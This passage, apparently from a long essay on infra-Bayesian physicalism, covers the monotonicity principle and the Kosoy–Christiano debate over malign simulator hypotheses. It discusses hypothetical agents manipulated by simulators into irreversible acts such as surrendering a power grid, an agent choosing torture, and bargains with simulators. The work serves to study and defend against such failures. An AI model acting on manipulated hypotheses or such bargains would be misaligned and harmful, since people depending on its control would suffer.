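The framework's best-known difficulty is the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that a program not run. Suppose an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The universe may run the agent's code on neither sight, one of them or both. The principle ranks "neither" worst and "both" best, so the agent cannot hate red rooms. It also makes death the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent, and it prevents an agent that cares about others from judging any world so full of suffering that it would be better if it didn't exist.

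This follows from the way the bridge transform handles ignorance. An agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal further computations. For instance, something smaller than quantum fields could encode suffering people. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it assumes that any program it dislikes is already running and that nothing it does will change this.

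*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, a critique from 2023, illustrates the problem with an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes that countless copies of this torture already exist inside quarks, so one more makes almost no difference. It doesn't assume that the ice cream already exists, because that would be good news. It therefore chooses to create and torture the person. Kosoy answered that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows for anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism makes this assumption to get mathematical properties that may be important for learning, but Kosoy didn't know whether they were necessary.

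A year after the original article, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025, removes monotonicity with a "conservative" bridge transform. The new transform starts from the accounts of what is running that fit a hypothesis and in which physics contains as little information as possible about the outputs of programs. Roughly, a program runs only if the hypothesis includes a reason why it must. An agent can then believe that a program isn't running, and can want it not to run.

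The new transform loses one property of the old one. Ruling out some of an agent's earlier possibilities should not create new possibilities about which programs are running, but now it can. In the post's example, an agent that knows nothing about how computation and physics are related becomes confident that they are unconnected. After it learns a program's output, it concludes that the program is running, which it had previously ruled out.

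The post calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining hole. Solomonoff proved a limit on an ordinary inductor's total error, but physicalist agents have no comparable theorem. In later notes, Kosoy proposes a definition of learning for them that focuses on mathematical facts. Learning about the physical world is not possible in general, because while an agent is still learning, it may fall into a trap it can't escape. Kosoy has also renamed the framework "formal computational realism", partly because it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about computation.

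Another of Kosoy's proposals brings bridge rules back, but for an AI's human user. The AI's hypotheses specify where the user is and what the user observes, so simulators regain their advantage. But the simulation hypotheses that convince the AI would be equally convincing to the user, so the two would at least not disagree about what is real.

### Thirty bits

Kosoy and Christiano discussed online how much physicalism would help against simulators. Kosoy claimed that malign hypotheses would survive but would lose their astronomical advantage over the true one. Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules takes away one of the simulators' advantages, but he did not think the problem would go away, because the simulators would still have the anthropic update.

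Kosoy replied that the remaining problem would be easier to handle with a confidence threshold. Such an agent considers every hypothesis above a certain weight and acts only if they all agree. If the honest hypothesis is among them, simulators can't falsify a prediction to make the agent do something irreversible, because the honest hypothesis will disagree. Kosoy and Appel similarly expect that algorithms based on "consensus" could defend a physicalist agent.

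Christiano answered that this works only if the honest hypothesis is close behind. If malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, less than one part in a billion is left for everything else, so he put the limit at 30 bits.

A lower threshold would let in a longer honest hypothesis, but also many false ones. In the earlier estimate, simulators save 351 bits by using a simple channel instead of a camera's coordinates. A threshold low enough to make up for this would also let in the theory that a towel over the camera changes the fine-structure constant, which takes only about 50 extra bits. The agent would then hesitate whenever someone covered the camera. Kosoy had made the general point, in reply to another reader, that an AI that stops for every tiny conflict will never do anything.

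Christiano did not think that removing bridge rules would be enough to bring the honest hypothesis within 30 bits. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis doesn't, since without bridge rules only those laws are left to explain. Kosoy's example was a fine-structure constant with the value that simulators like to simulate. But that would be real evidence of a simulation, and an agent would be right to take it seriously. Christiano's next reply did not name anything else that simulators could explain.

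The earlier inequality for simulators who divide their output among important data streams gives a rough idea of what the anthropic update could do alone. Without bridge rules, C disappears, and the simulators come out ahead only if

L′ + S′ < log₂(1/W),

where W is now the total weight of the worlds in which someone makes important decisions with the prior. The figures in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* put the left-hand side at 96 bits and part of the right-hand side at 30 to 40, so the honest hypothesis leads by at least 56 bits. The lead disappears if worlds with important decisions are much rarer than this, for example one in 2^100 by weight.

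The calculation can't settle the matter for physicalism, because it assumes that simulators must divide their universe's weight among the worlds they copy. In Kosoy and Appel's framework, a universe keeps its full weight for every agent it runs, and loses influence only if the agent's choices make little difference there. A simulators' universe with very short laws could therefore outweigh ours even though its simulators also copy many other worlds.

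Kosoy also suspects that two physicalist agents in the same universe must reach the same beliefs. A Cartesian AI and its user can see the same evidence and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation, because each starts from its own point of view. If physicalists can't disagree in this way, simulators could not deceive the AI without also convincing the user. In the discussion, Kosoy had not proved such a theorem or stated it exactly.

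### Choosing policies instead of predicting

Christiano preferred to solve the problem with decision theory. An agent would start from what it values and choose the action with the best expected consequences. It would use induction only to find out how its choices are connected to the things it values. The prior would give weight to whole worlds and would no longer refer to the agent's experiences.

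Dai's updateless decision theory is the best-known method of this kind. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies what to do after every possible series of observations. It scores each policy by adding up the consequences in all worlds, each multiplied by the world's weight. It never tries to determine which of these worlds it is in. Kosoy describes infra-Bayesian physicalism as a formal version of this theory with a more careful account of what an agent can value.

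Suppose that after a certain data stream, an agent has to decide whether to give up control of a power grid. In the real world, this would do a million units of harm. In the simulators' world it would bring one unit of benefit, because the simulation ends soon afterwards. Suppose also that the simulators' world has 1,000 times the weight of the real one. The policy of giving up control then scores

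1,000 × 1 − 1 × 1,000,000 = −999,000.

The agent keeps control, although an inductor with the same weights would assign 99.9 per cent probability to being in the simulation. Christiano makes the general point that malign hypotheses may dominate predictions about one's own experiences without dominating the things one considers morally valuable.

This protection depends on how much weight each universe gets and what is at stake in it. If the laws and starting conditions of the simulators' universe take 100 fewer bits to specify, it has about 10^30 times the weight of ours, and even a tiny benefit there outweighs a disaster here. The simulators could also raise the stakes by promising the agent something it values in their universe. Kosoy notes that their strategy resembles a bargain between agents who cannot communicate, so a decision theory that refuses such bargains might also block the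 simulators. An agent that accepts these bargains might give up the grid without having any false beliefs, because it expects a fair exchange.

The agent also needs values that don't depend on a data stream. Christiano expects it to be vulnerable again, with or without bridge rules, if it has to learn what a human wants by applying Solomonoff induction to observations of that person. Kosoy and Appel find a similar weakness in agents that value physical objects such as paperclips. Such an agent's hypotheses would need a rule for finding paperclips among quantum fields, and simulators could arrange their universe to make that rule short. Physicalist agents avoid this by valuing computations, so a physicalist paperclip maximiser wants the universe to run a simulation of physics that contains many paperclips, and it can't prefer real paperclips to simulated ones.

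Both approaches give up an account of what an agent should expect to see. Kosoy says that physicalism has no subjective expectations as such, only a formula for evaluating policies. A physicalist hypothesis may imply that the universe runs the agent with both a red room and a green room as input, but it assigns no probability to the agent seeing one or the other. Christiano acknowledges that anyone who wants induction as a part of reasoning in its own right, not just as a step towards good decisions, needs a different approach.

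We can recover something like a probability from the bets an agent would accept, but the result depends on the stakes. Suppose the next bit is 0 under the honest hypothesis and 1 under the simulator hypothesis, with the same weights of 1 to 1,000 as before. The agent should bet on 0 if the winnings feed people in the real world but are worthless in a simulation that is about to end, and on 1 if they are equally valuable in both worlds. Someone who only wants to predict what the camera will record next therefore still has to specify the stakes.
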